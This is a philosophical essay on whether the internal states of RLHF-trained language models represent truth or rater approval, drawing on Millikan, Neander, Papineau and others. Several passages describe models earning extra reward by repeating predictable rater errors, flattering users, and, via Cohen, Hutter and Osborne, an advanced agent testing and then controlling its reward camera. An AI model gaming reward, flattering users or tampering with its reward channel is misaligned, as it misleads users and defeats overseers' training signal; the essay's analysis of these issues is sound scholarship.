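A defender of approval could accept that everything is about reward, but *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that a system trained on reward must pursue reward. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to reach pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Policy gradient training need not produce such an agent, because it strengthens whatever led to reward, which may have been a state that responds to pizza. The essay is about what agents pursue, not what their states mean, but the screening-off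 argument depends on the same step the essay rejects, from "reward strengthened this" to "this is aimed at reward".

Truth can cause reward even if approval screens it off from reward. An intermediate cause normally screens off the causes before it without turning them into mere correlates. For example, a switch turns on a lamp by closing a circuit, even though the switch's position makes no further difference to the light once the circuit is closed. If raters approved most of the 900 true answers because they knew or had checked that they were true, then truth caused approval and, through approval, reward. In Sober's terms, there was then selection for truth as well as for approval, whereas there was no selection for the colour of the balls.

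How much the truth of an answer influenced its rating depends on how the rater judged it. A rater who looks up the capital of Australia would have given a different rating if the capital were different. If a rater instead approves an answer because it repeats what everybody says, the fact affects the rating only through its influence on what people say. Two groups of raters could judge in these different ways and still each approve the true answer 900 times, so the number of approvals doesn't measure how much truth contributed.

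One of Fodor's examples better supports the claim that rewards select for truth, although he used it for another purpose. Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the ones with elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices. She selects for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. Fodor's complaint was that natural selection has nothing in mind. Raters have intentions as Granny does, so a rater who sets out to reward true answers seems, on Fodor's account, to select for truth, even if the true answers are always the ones that win approval.

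This settles what the rater is selecting for, but it may not settle what the model's states are for. Imagine two raters who make identical choices on all 1,000 questions, one because she cares about truth and the other because he wants answers that his employer will like. Training on either rater's choices produces the same model. If the raters' aims fix the functions, the model's states track truth in the first case and the employer's preferences in the second, though nothing inside the model differs. This is consistent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that identical parameters can differ in content when their histories differ. But the raters' aims can explain why the states persisted only through the choices they led to, and those choices were the same.

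Aims also vary between raters. A paid rater may have a page of instructions about accuracy, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up button may mean only that they liked the answer. Developers pool these judgements, whereas Granny's case has a clear answer because it involves one person with one purpose.

### Only predictable mistakes can be tracked

The habit of always giving the approved answer would earn 1,000 points, but a model can have this habit only if something available to it indicates which answer the raters will approve. Knowing the truth is enough for the 900 questions on which they approve the true answer, but for the other 100 the model has to anticipate the raters' mistake.

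Suppose first that the raters' mistakes are slips, such as misreadings and wrong clicks, scattered at random over the questions. Nothing in a new prompt then predicts a slip, so a model that knows the true answers can't do better on new questions than by giving them, which earns 90 per cent of the points. It might memorise individual slips if training repeats the same questions many times, but this wouldn't help with new questions. Since no state could track random slips in general, selection can't favour a state for tracking them.

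Now suppose that 60 of the 100 mistakes come from a popular myth, and that the model can recognise the questions it affects. If raters always approve the myth on those 60 questions, a model that repeats it there and tells the truth everywhere else earns 960 points, 60 more than a truthful model. If the model can only pick out a larger group of 80 questions, and raters approve the myth on 60 of them, repeating the myth throughout the group earns 60 points there instead of the 20 that truthful answers would earn, which brings the model's total to 940. A model earns more points by departing from the truth whenever it can pick out a group of questions on which raters are wrong more than half the time.

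Confident wording is a limited guide to such groups. In the worst case for truth, all 100 mistakes are approvals of a confident falsehood. The confident answer is then false in 300 pairs, and raters still approve the true answer in 200 of them. A model that can identify the true answer therefore loses points by following confident wording instead, unless something else marks out the pairs in which the wording misleads raters. When a model can't identify the true answer, following the wording earns about 80 per cent of the points, against 50 per cent for guessing, if raters behave on those questions as they do overall. In this example, training should strengthen reliance on surface cues mainly on questions where the model can't identify the true answer.

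In RLHF, the reward model can add its own mistakes, and those too can be predictable. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a reward model trained on preferences to judge how well a robot performed a scratching motion. The model received all the information it needed to identify the motion but did not learn to do so. The researchers suspect that it relied on simpler correlations involving only a few variables.

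These results limit what a state can do, and so what training can have selected it to do. A state gains no reward by departing from truth when raters' mistakes are random, but when the mistakes are predictable, a state that anticipates them can earn reward that a truth-tracking state cannot. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of state a trained model has. A defender of approval can accept all this and still argue that even the states that follow the truth have the function of tracking approval. On this view, truth is the best sign of approval available to them, much as small dark moving things are the frog's best available sign of food.

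### Distal and proximal models of reward

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a related ambiguity for very capable future agents that form hypotheses about where their reward comes from. Cohen explains the paper's main example in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays, without error, how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

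Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. The two numbers are equal as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Cohen thinks we should call both models equally correct if the agent never interferes with this channel.

The agent could test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. Cohen argues that an agent that plans rationally will want to run such a test if it takes little effort and neither model seems far more plausible at the outset. Once it learned that the proximal model is right, the agent would have a reason to control what the camera sees. He doesn't expect this from every agent.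 A chess program would have no reason to run such a test, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is so much simpler than any hypothesis about computers and cameras.

Cohen took the two terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which concerns the causes of a state, but he applies them to the causes of the reward. Truth comes before approval in the chain of causes leading to a reward, so it counts as more distal. In preference tuning, a question on which the rater is wrong plays the role of the piece of paper. If the model gives the false answer and is rewarded, the result counts against the hypothesis that reward follows truth. This test would be impossible with perfect raters. The model needn't plan it, because it tries out different answers anyway.

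The interviewers asked whether one could teach the agent the right model by showing it some misleading papers in training and pressing a button to cancel the resulting rewards. Cohen replied that the proximal model would need only a small amendment to say that reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. He conceded that enough such complications might make the proximal model too cumbersome for the agent to consider. Developers who bring in experts to overrule mistaken raters face a similar difficulty. The new ratings count against the hypothesis that reward follows the first rater's approval, but they fit the hypothesis that it follows the approval of whoever gives the final rating.

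The parallel is about evidence and doesn't extend to content. Cohen's agent has two hypotheses and is trying to work out which is true. Each hypothesis is already about something, either the box or the camera, whereas a theory of content has to explain how a model's states come to be about anything. A state in a language model might earn reward for years without the model ever considering a hypothesis about reward. The interviewers made a similar point about people, who were selected for reproductive success but mostly don't aim at it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and that training in a computer can also test behaviour in imagined circumstances, so he expects training to produce agents that aim at reward more directly. *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't directly contradict this, because it deals with methods that adjust behaviour without giving the agent a model of the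 world to plan with.

Cohen also considered a system that only answers questions and whose operator rewards it for saying things that seem true. He expected it to maximise plausibility. An expert operator, or one who could demand arguments, might make it hard for an answer to seem true without being true.

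## What would the states be about on Millikan's theory?

The record of rewards fits several functions, so a theory of content needs a further rule for choosing among them. Ruth Millikan's rule starts from how other mechanisms use a state rather than from what triggers it. She developed it for animals and human language, and applying it to a language model involves choices she never had to make.

### The rule

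On Millikan's account, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, and selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with beavers. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. We can find out what the splash means in three steps:

1. Find the consumer. Here it is the beavers that dive.
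2. Find what the consumer's past successes consisted in, meaning the effects that explain why consumers of this kind still exist. Diving helped beavers to escape danger.
3. Find the condition that the signal had to match for those successes to come about in the normal way. Diving led to an escape only if there was danger near the place and time of the splash, so the splash means that there is danger here and now.

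Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, as a technical term for the way success came about on the occasions that explain the consumer's survival, however rare they were. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm mostly in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle. Lucky successes don't count. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool to drink from on the way, its belief about the stream is still false.

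In the frog, the consumer of state R is the prey-catching mechanism. Past mechanisms of this kind succeeded by feeding frogs, and a snap fed a frog only if there was food where the tongue landed. R therefore means "frog food there".

The rule also gives a reason for leaving out the pattern on the retina, although one was present at every successful snap. Once R has set off the tongue, the frog gets a meal if there is food in the right place, however R was produced. The retinal pattern explains how R came to match the food, not how the snap led to a meal. On Millikan's definition, which Martínez quotes, the explanation should be the least detailed one that leads from the mechanism and its circumstances to its success. Those circumstances must be "uniform over as large a number of historical cases as possible".

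### What counts as success for a language model

We can return to the state that arises when a model processes a claim and that pushes the answer towards endorsing it, and assume that this state appears partway through the model's layers, the successive stages that transform its activations. We can treat the earlier layers as the producer and the later layers, which compose the answer, as the consumer. Training adjusts both together, so they meet Millikan's requirement that producer and consumer fit each other. The second step is difficult because there are two reasonable accounts of what the later layers' past successes consisted in.

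On one account, success meant getting reward, since reward determined how preference tuning changed the later layers. The model described earlier earns 960 points by repeating a popular myth on 60 of the 1,000 questions and telling the truth on the rest. Raters would accept the claim in all 960 successes, but it was true in only 900. More of the successes share acceptability than truth, so on this account the state's content is roughly "raters will accept this".

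For a model that always gives the true answer, counting cases can't decide between truth and approval, since all 900 of its rewarded claims were both true and acceptable to raters. Someone who thinks the states are about approval can then appeal to Millikan's preference for the least detailed explanation. On this view, endorsing a claim led to reward because raters would accept it. The claim's truth explains why they would accept it, much as being a fly explains why something is food for a frog, but the explanation of the model's success can leave out that detail.

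The objection that "raters will accept this" merely redescribes the success applies equally to "food", because something is food if it can nourish whoever eats it. A claim can be acceptable to raters even if nobody ever rates it, just as a fly can be food even if no frog catches it. A more serious problem, which the screening-off argument also faced, is that in RLHF the condition common to every reward is a high score from the reward model. If success is reward, human approval is ruled out for the same reason that truth was.

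The other account concerns why the model is still in use. Reward explains how the weights reached their present values, but developers also choose which versions to release, and users can abandon a model whose answers disappoint them. Millikan's definition of function suits this part of the history well. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines an item as having a proper function if it is a reproduction of earlier items that performed the function and exists partly because they did. Preference tuning adjusts a single set of weights, but a company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of those weights and keeps making more while the earlier ones prove useful.

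Suppose a user asks which fuse a kettle needs and buys the one the model names. If the answer is true, the kettle works, whatever a rater would have thought of it. If developers and users kept the model because of answers like this, the condition the state had to match was the truth of the claim.

Continued use gives only limited support to the view that the states are about truth. People also keep using a model because it is pleasant or flattering, and they often never find out whether an answer was true. In those cases the model stays in use because users approve of its answers, as raters did in training. Decisions to keep a model also apply to all its states at once. Natural selection acts on whole frogs too, but over many generations frogs with slightly different detectors competed with one another. Developers seldom choose between two models that differ in a single state. Continued use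 therefore explains why the model exists better than it explains why the model has this particular state, for which reward is the better explanation. On balance, Millikan's rule favours approval for states that preference tuning shaped, but it favours truth where raters, developers or users checked the answers before rewarding them or keeping the model.

Flattery sharpens the choice between the two accounts. If raters reward a model for telling a bad poet that his poem is excellent, the answer succeeds because it is false. Papineau supposes, in a parallel human case, that people's inflated beliefs about their own social standing keep them enterprising. He says that such a belief has two functions, guiding action towards what the person wants and keeping up morale, and that only the first determines its content. Someone who holds that the model's state is about truth could likewise treat winning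 approval as a second function of that state. But Papineau's solution relies on desires that true beliefs help to satisfy, and it is unclear what would take the place of those desires in a language model.

The case for a connection to truth is stronger for the model's sentences than for its states. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's account of language, on which words and grammatical forms survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from them. On this account, a declarative sentence has the function of giving its hearer a true belief. A language model learns from past uses of these words and forms, so the sentences it produces belong to the same lineage and keep their ordinary meanings. This doesn't settle the content of the states that lead to the sentences, and Grindrod doubts that training gives these models states with mental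 content. In people too, a sentence can differ in content from the state that led to it. A salesman's sentence "this car has had one owner" is about the car, even if he said it because of a belief about what the customer wanted to hear.

### Whether the developers' intentions can decide

Developers often want their models to give accurate answers, and under a second clause in Millikan's definition, that purpose might help determine the functions of the models' states. An item can also get a function from whatever produced it, as the patterns on an octopus's skin do. Millikan calls these functions derived proper functions. They help to explain why a can opener too defective to ever open a can is still for opening cans: its function comes from its maker's purpose. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory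 needs such functions, partly to deal with traits that first appear during an individual's life. A state that first appears during training is new in a similar way.

If developers build a model to give true answers, a state that leads it to endorse claims might derive the function of matching the truth from the developers' purpose. It would have that function even if every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia. Training would then have produced a defective state, as a factory can produce a defective can opener. The state would also already have its function on the day of release, before any user had a reason to keep the model.

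But developers may also want a model that customers enjoy, or one that makes money, and these purposes would confer functions in the same way. Developers also don't design individual states the way the maker of a can opener shapes its blade to cut. They usually don't know that a given state exists. The purpose of the whole model gives a function to one of its states only if the state is there to serve that purpose, and the dispute is about whether this state is there to produce true answers or acceptable ones.

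Relying on intentions also creates a problem for the argument from post-training. A developer's intention is already about something, so a theory of content that started from it would be circular. Coelho Mollo and Millière also set out to show that a model's states can be about the world independently of the meaning that people project onto them.

Millikan's reply to the charge of circularity is that intentions have proper functions of their own, which coincide with their contents, so the explanation can continue from the developer's intention back to the history that gave it a function. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects that, although intentions plausibly have proper functions, these functions are not the only reason intentions are purposeful.

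Even if Millikan is right, this conclusion is weaker than the one the argument from post-training was meant to support. The state would be about truth because its makers meant it to be, much as the pointer on a fuel gauge means "empty" because a designer marked the dial that way. A sceptic who thinks that all the meaning in a language model comes from people could accept this without changing their mind.

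### How specific the content becomes

Even if we settle on truth or approval as the condition for success, we face Karen Neander's objection that Millikan's rule doesn't stop at such simple contents. Her example is the male hoverfly, whose detector sends him darting after passing females. Bergman quotes her argument that the chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. If the detector's content includes every condition for success, a male who chases an infertile female has misrepresented her. The fuse example raises the same problem. The user benefited only if the answer was true, the user read it correctly and the shop sold the right fuse, but "true, and the shop has it in stock" is an absurd content for the state.

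Millikan replied that we must also consider the producer. A detector can be about fertile females only if the visual system has the function of making signals that correspond to them, which would require it to respond to signs of fertility. The male hoverfly never encounters such signs. Similarly, the text that a language model processes may contain nothing that bears on the stock of a particular shop.

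Martínez answered that the detector does carry information about fertility. Suppose 1,000 objects fly past a male, of which 100 are female hoverflies and 80 of those are fertile. His detector fires at all 100 females and at 50 of the other objects. The chance that an object is a fertile female is 8 per cent, but if the detector has fired at it, the chance is 80 in 150, or about 53 per cent.

Millikan used a stricter comparison. Among females, 80 per cent are fertile whether or not the detector has fired, so the firing gives no further information about fertility. Martínez objected that Millikan applied this comparison selectively. To show that the detector carries information about females, she compared its targets with hoverflies in general, and on that comparison it also carries information about fertile females. Millikan then suggested to him that she could accept "fertile female" as the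 content, provided that nothing more specific followed. Martínez thinks something more specific does follow, because if 60 of the females are fertile and will also avoid being eaten before they reproduce, the firing raises the chance of meeting one of these from 6 to 40 per cent.

Martínez has a strong objection to Millikan's attempt to keep fertility out of the content. Millikan's stricter comparison is still useful for a language model, because we can use either truth or approval as the background for testing the other. In the 1,000-question example, raters accept 900 of the true answers and 100 of the false ones. The table compares a state that occurs for exactly the true answers with one that occurs for the myth on 60 questions and for the true answer on the other 940.

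| | Without knowing whether the state occurs | If the truth-following state occurs | If the myth-repeating state occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true answer is acceptable | 90% | 90% | about 96% |
| Chance that an acceptable answer is true | 90% | 100% | about 94% |

The truth-following state carries information about truth beyond what approval provides, but none about approval beyond what truth provides. By Millikan's comparison, its producer can detect truth but can't detect approval separately. This favours truth as the state's content, even if success is reward. The myth-repeating state adds information about both, so the comparison doesn't favour either as its content. Millikan's reply to the hoverfly objection thus makes content depend partly on what the earlier layers can distinguish, which researchers can investigate experimentally.

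Popular belief is harder to rule out than approval. The earlier layers receive only text, and a state might occur for exactly the claims that people generally make. Among those claims, the state's occurrence wouldn't make a claim any more likely to be true, so by Millikan's comparison the state would be about what people believe. To be about truth, it would have to match the truth more closely than popular opinion does, for example because the model gives more weight to expert writing or works out the answer itself.

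### Papineau's specific functions

David Papineau also looks to the consumer, but he limits which of its successes count. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. If oxygen doesn't circulate, the heart may still be working properly, because the problem may be in the lungs. Papineau therefore says that the heart's specific function is to pump blood. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single component.

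The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. Papineau concludes that R means "flying insect", not "food" or "something that will help me reproduce". He had earlier thought R's content was indeterminate, because R might equally belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or digesting prey. He now replies that R appears only when we analyse the catching system into its parts, so it belongs to that system. Bergman objects that this doesn't explain why the system's specific function is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects. The frog has no other system for avoiding poison, so catching a poisonous insect can't be another system's failure.

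In a language model, specific functions would remove some of the remote conditions for success. The later layers do not malfunction when the shop has run out of fuses, or when a true answer leads a user to a decision that turns out badly for other reasons. If success is reward, the specific function might be to secure a favourable judgement, and the content would not include the later changes to the weights.

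However, the test of fault doesn't decide between truth and approval. Suppose a confused rater rejects a true answer. If the later layers' job was to endorse true claims, we could say that they did it and the rater failed, as when a healthy heart pumps blood past damaged lungs. If their job was to endorse what raters accept, the layers failed. The heart and lungs have separate jobs because selection shaped each of them within one animal. No similar history gave the rater the job of recognising the truth and the model the job of stating it, unless we count the developers' intentions.

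### The kimu

Paul Pietroski uses a story to test what Millikan's theory implies when a state's trigger has little to do with its benefit. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. They escape the snorf as a result, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

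On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf, because climbing towards red things helped the kimu only when it took them away from snorf. Pietroski finds this implausible and thinks B is simply about red. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of them.

A language model could have a state with the same structure. Suppose a state occurs whenever a claim in the prompt comes with a citation, and leads the model to endorse the claim. Suppose also that training strengthened this state because raters usually accept claims with citations. The citation corresponds to the colour red, and acceptability to raters to safety from snorf. The equivalent of planting the red flag would be to attach a citation to a claim that any rater would reject. If the model endorses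 that claim, the state is mistaken on Millikan's rule, with reward as success, because its content is that raters will accept the claim. On Pietroski's view the state is correct, because there is a citation. The model might have no other state that responds to raters, just as the kimu have none that responds to snorf.

Millikan accepts the verdict about the kimu. She distinguishes the properties that a state represents from the properties that cause it, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think of something as food, since nutritional value is invisible. This reply matters even more for a language model, because neither truth nor acceptability is a visible property of text. If a state could be about only what triggers it, the model's state could not be about either one, and would instead be about citations or other surface cues. But the tortoise example shows only that a state can be about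 something invisible, which doesn't establish that the kimu's state is about something invisible.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict by arguing that it makes better sense of what the kimu do. Wanting to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. Critics can reply that a desire to see red is reason enough, or that the contents assigned by a science of the mind don't have to make behaviour reasonable. In the language model's case, Price's standard counts against taking the citation to be the content, since the mere presence of a citation is a poor reason to endorse a claim. The standard helps less in choosing between the other candidates, because "this is true" is an excellent reason to endorse a claim, but so is "raters will accept this" for a system that training has shaped to win approval.

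Papineau's answer depends on how many uses the state has. If B does nothing except send the kimu uphill, he sees nothing wrong with the content "snorf-free". If B also helped them find apples and avoid blood, its content would be the condition that all these activities depend on, which might well be red. By this reasoning, a citation state that only promotes endorsement could be about acceptability, while one that also helps the model format references and continue bibliographies would be about citations.

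Papineau's answer also gives those who think the states are about truth an argument that doesn't rely on the developers' intentions. Preference tuning often works with states that pretraining has already built, and some of these may have uses that no rater ever rewarded. A state that distinguishes true claims from false ones could help a model predict the next line of an encyclopaedia, or the reply of a character who corrects a mistake. The success of those predictions didn't depend on whether raters found them acceptable. If preference tuning only gave such a state the additional use of winning raters' endorsement, the condition common to all its uses would be truth, or perhaps what people generally believe, rather than approval.

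## What would the states be about on Neander's theory?

Karen Neander's rule depends on what the mechanism that produces a state responds to, whereas Millikan's depends on how other mechanisms use the state. In a 1995 paper, the source of the antelope example, Neander pointed out that a part can perform one function by performing another. Her later work explains which of these nested functions determines what a state is about. The fullest version, in *A Mark of the Mental* (Neander 2017), covers only sensory-perceptual states such as the frog's R. She didn't write about language models, and it isn't obvious which of their states, if any, count as perceptual.

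### Functions to respond

On the selected-effects account, a function is an effect. This is awkward for a theory that ties a state's content to its causes, because having a certain cause isn't something a state does. Neander's solution is the response function. A system responds to a thing when that thing causes it to do something, and selection can favour a system for responding. In a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, Martínez repeats Neander's example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. For many animals, producing it when the light fades works better than producing it when the light brightens or at random, so selection can favour the link between fading light and melatonin production.

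Millikan had already recognised functions of this kind. One of her examples is the device that changes a chameleon's skin to match whatever the animal is sitting on. As Martínez points out, Millikan and Neander agree that such functions exist but disagree about their role in determining content.

Neander's core thesis is that a perceptual state R is about C if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to things that are C, in virtue of their being C. The last phrase is needed because an event has many properties and only some of them affect what it causes. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out her test. Suppose that something which is both C and Q causes R. It does so in virtue of being C, and not in virtue of being Q, if two things are true:

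1. If it had been C but not Q, R would still have occurred.
2. If it had been Q but not C, R would not have occurred.

### Small, dark and moving

Neander's main example is the toad, because biologists have studied in detail how it detects prey. The T5(2) cells in its brain fire when a worm crawls past, and the toad usually tries to catch it. Balthazar applies the test to these cells. They would also fire at a piece of cardboard with the worm's shape and movement, but not at food without them. The worm therefore makes the cells fire because it is small, elongated and moving lengthways, not because it is a worm or food.

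The circuit explains this result. According to *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018), the T5(2) cells receive excitatory signals from one group of cells and inhibitory signals from another, both of which take input from the retina. The balance between these signals makes the T5(2) cells respond best to rectangles moving lengthways and to moving squares with sides up to 43 per cent of the width of the toad's snout. Nutritional value makes no difference to the circuit. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads, but it triggers the cells and toads try to catch it.

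By the same reasoning, the content of the frog's R is "small, dark, moving thing". Selection favoured visual systems that responded to such things because they were often nutritious. But no ancestral frog's visual system responded to nutritional value itself, and selection can't have favoured a system for a sensitivity it never had. So nutrition helps explain why these visual systems spread, but R isn't about nutrition. For the same reason, R isn't about uninfected food, even if only uninfected meals helped frogs to reproduce.

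On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no error, because the pellet is small, dark and moving, as R represents it to be. R would be mistaken if it occurred in response to something large and looming, or to the experimenter's hand, as it does after certain brain injuries. Misrepresentation can also occur without an injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person's state for red could be mistaken in a colour-contrast illusion.

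Some philosophers assumed that R must be about flies or food, since otherwise the frog could never be wrong. Neander can answer that errors are still possible and that the content she assigns is more useful to scientists. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, identify two principles behind her argument. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and visual content must come from the processing of what the retinas supply. "Small, elongated and moving" helps to explain how the toad's circuit processes a red earthworm, whereas "prey" does not. But this favors low content only if the aim is to explain visual processing, and explaining why the toad snaps may require "prey" as well.

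### The distality clause

The core thesis doesn't solve the distality problem. If selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to small dark moving things, it also favoured it for responding to the retinal patterns they produce. Neander therefore adds a second condition. With S for the producing system and Q for any cause nearer to R than C, R is about C and not about Q if:

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
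2. where selection favoured S for producing R in response to both C and Q, it favoured the response to Q because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

For the frog, C is a small dark moving thing and Q is the retinal pattern. Responding to the pattern was useful because it was the frog's means of responding to the object. The reverse is not true, so R is about the object.

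Neander applies the clause only to candidates that have already passed the core thesis. "Food" has not passed, because the fly doesn't cause R in virtue of being food. So her theory doesn't let us take another step and say that responding to small dark moving things was a means of responding to food.

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the clause is consistent with the theory's basic idea. One source of tension may be the test that eliminated food. If an experimenter shone the right pattern onto the retina with no object present, R would occur, and if the object passed in total darkness, R would not. The same test therefore seems to rule out the object in favour of the pattern. Neander can reply that the test compares two properties of one event, whereas the object and the pattern are separate links in a causal chain. She then needs a principled way to tell these two cases apart.

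Martínez raises a related difficulty using a theorem from information theory called the data-processing inequality. If the object affects R only through the retinal pattern, then

I(object; R) ≤ I(retinal pattern; R)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. R carries at least as much information about the pattern as about the object. A theory that emphasises what the toad's cells can discriminate will therefore struggle to explain why they are about anything outside the toad. Martínez also objects that causal claims depend on context. In some contexts it's perfectly reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to their visible features, and in those contexts "bug" passes the core thesis too.

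Peter Schulte thinks the clause can give states the wrong contents. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, by Garson, retells Schulte's example of an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads try to catch these insects only when they are red, and this habit evolved because toads need potassium. Potassium makes these insects red, whereas being food doesn't make a fly small, dark or moving. Potassium is thus a further link in the causal chain, and the toad responds to it by responding to red. The clause therefore makes the toad's state about potassium, although Neander meant perceptual states to be about visible properties. Schulte accepts that the clause is consistent with the rest of her theory, but he prefers a condition based on perceptual constancy, which he defends against Garson's criticisms in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

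### Ratings come after answers

In a language model, the state that pushes an answer towards endorsing a claim corresponds to R, and the earlier layers that produce this state correspond to the frog's visual system. A rater judges the answer only after it is finished, so the rating can't have caused the state that helped produce the answer. Neander's core thesis therefore rules out "a rater approves of this answer" as the state's content, however much approval contributed to the model's training.

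A defender of approval needs a candidate that exists before the answer does. The obvious one is the standing fact that people like the raters accept claims of this kind. Such facts have a causal role, since the raters' standards determined the earlier ratings, which changed the weights. But Balthazar draws on Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. Turning the key triggers a car engine's starting, while the engine's design and assembly are structuring causes of it. In Neander's theory, the triggering cause determines content. Raters' standards helped structure the model, but they do not trigger the state when the model reads a prompt. If the raters changed their standards tomorrow, the state would occur as before until someone retrained the model.

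On Neander's theory, a state could be about the user's belief, which predicts approval well and, unlike approval, is present early enough to cause the state. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the capital is Sydney," and later clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The user's belief caused the wording, which triggers a state that pushes the model towards agreeing. If users tend to reward agreement, training strengthened the response to such wording because it was a means of responding to what users believe. Both of Neander's conditions for this content then seem to hold. The state would be mistaken if the user were only playing devil's advocate.

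### Whether a state can respond to truth

Williams's story about Poland provides a way to test whether the state responds to truth. Suppose that, in a model trained before the capital moved, the state occurs for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and not for "Kraków is the capital of Poland". After the move, it still occurs for the first claim, which is now false, and still doesn't occur for the second, which is now true. The state therefore responds to something other than truth, as the toad's cells respond to cardboard. The natural candidate is a complicated feature of the wording, the textual equivalent of "small, dark, moving".

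That test may be too demanding, since news of the move could not have reached the model. A fact can, however, reach the model through the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a thermometer reading of −3 °C and asks whether to cover the plants tonight. The temperature caused the reading, and the reading caused the text that triggers the state. The temperature is therefore a triggering cause of the state, as potassium is in Schulte's example.

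Whether the state is about the temperature depends on how people rated earlier answers. If raters only compared each answer with the pasted reading, they would have given the same ratings even if all the thermometers had been broken, so training favoured responding to readings regardless of their connection with temperature. If users rated the advice after seeing whether their plants survived, the ratings depended on how cold it really was. Training then favoured responding to readings as a means of responding to temperature, and Neander's clause makes the state about temperature.

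Most general knowledge, by contrast, reaches a model through its training text. If Sydney had always been Australia's capital, that text would have been different, and so would the weights. But the fact that Canberra is the capital is then a structuring cause, like the raters' standards. It doesn't trigger anything when somebody types a question about Australia. On a strict reading, Neander's theory therefore gives little support to truth in cases like the Canberra example used to illustrate the argument from post-training. One can object that a person who learned the capital at school still has thoughts about Canberra, even if nothing about the city triggers them now. But this may only mean that memory needs a different theory from perception.

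Truth is a more plausible content for states involved in arithmetic. Whether "17 × 24 = 408" is correct depends only on what the symbols mean, so changing a digit can make the claim false. A state produced by real calculation could respond to correctness much as the toad's cells respond to shape, and training on checked answers would favour this sensitivity. For most other claims, the wording alone doesn't determine whether they are true.

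### Means to truth and means to approval

The citation state occurs when a claim comes with a citation, and it leads the model to endorse the claim. The core thesis makes this state about citations, as it makes the state of Pietroski's kimu about red. Neander's distality clause doesn't make it about approval, even if training favoured the response to citations as a means to approval. The clause requires a means of *responding* to something, and approval was a result of the model's response. Responding to small dark moving things was likewise a means of getting fed, but that doesn't make R about being fed.

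Truth is a better candidate, because a writer may cite a source after finding good evidence for a claim. The truth of the claim is then among the causes of the citation. Whether training favoured the state because of this causal link depends on the raters. Suppose the state leads a model to endorse 100 claims with citations. Some raters check the sources and approve only the true claims, while others approve all 100 because they have citations.

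| | Approvals if 90 of the claims are true | Approvals if 50 of the claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who check the sources | 90 | 50 |
| Raters who just like citations | 100 | 100 |

The connection between citations and truth affects the reward only with the first group. With that group, training favoured responding to citations because doing so was a means of responding to truth, so the clause makes the state about truth. With the second group, the state remains about citations.

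In the first case, as in Schulte's, a hidden property causes a visible cue, and selection favours a response to the cue because of the hidden property. Anyone who uses Neander's clause to argue that the model's state is about truth should therefore accept that the toad's state is about potassium. If they think the toad's state is about red instead, they need a different argument for truth.

With the second group of raters, a false claim with a citation triggers the state without any error, just as a pellet does in the frog. A commenter on *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, a LessWrong post about interpreting AI models, suggests looking at predictions instead. Suppose a neuron fires both for horses and for cows seen at night. If its firing leads to an even split between expecting brown fur and expecting black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe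 what it means. If it leads to a confident expectation of a horse, and the light comes on and reveals a cow, the firing was a mistake. By the same standard, the citation state would be mistaken if it led the model to expect other sources to confirm a claim that they contradict. But this standard depends on the state's effects, so it is closer to Millikan's approach than to Neander's.

### Causes and correlations

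Collier argues that Neander should drop the requirement that a state's content be among its causes. On his probabilistic definition, R carries information about C if R's occurrence changes the probability of C:

P(C | R) ≠ P(C)

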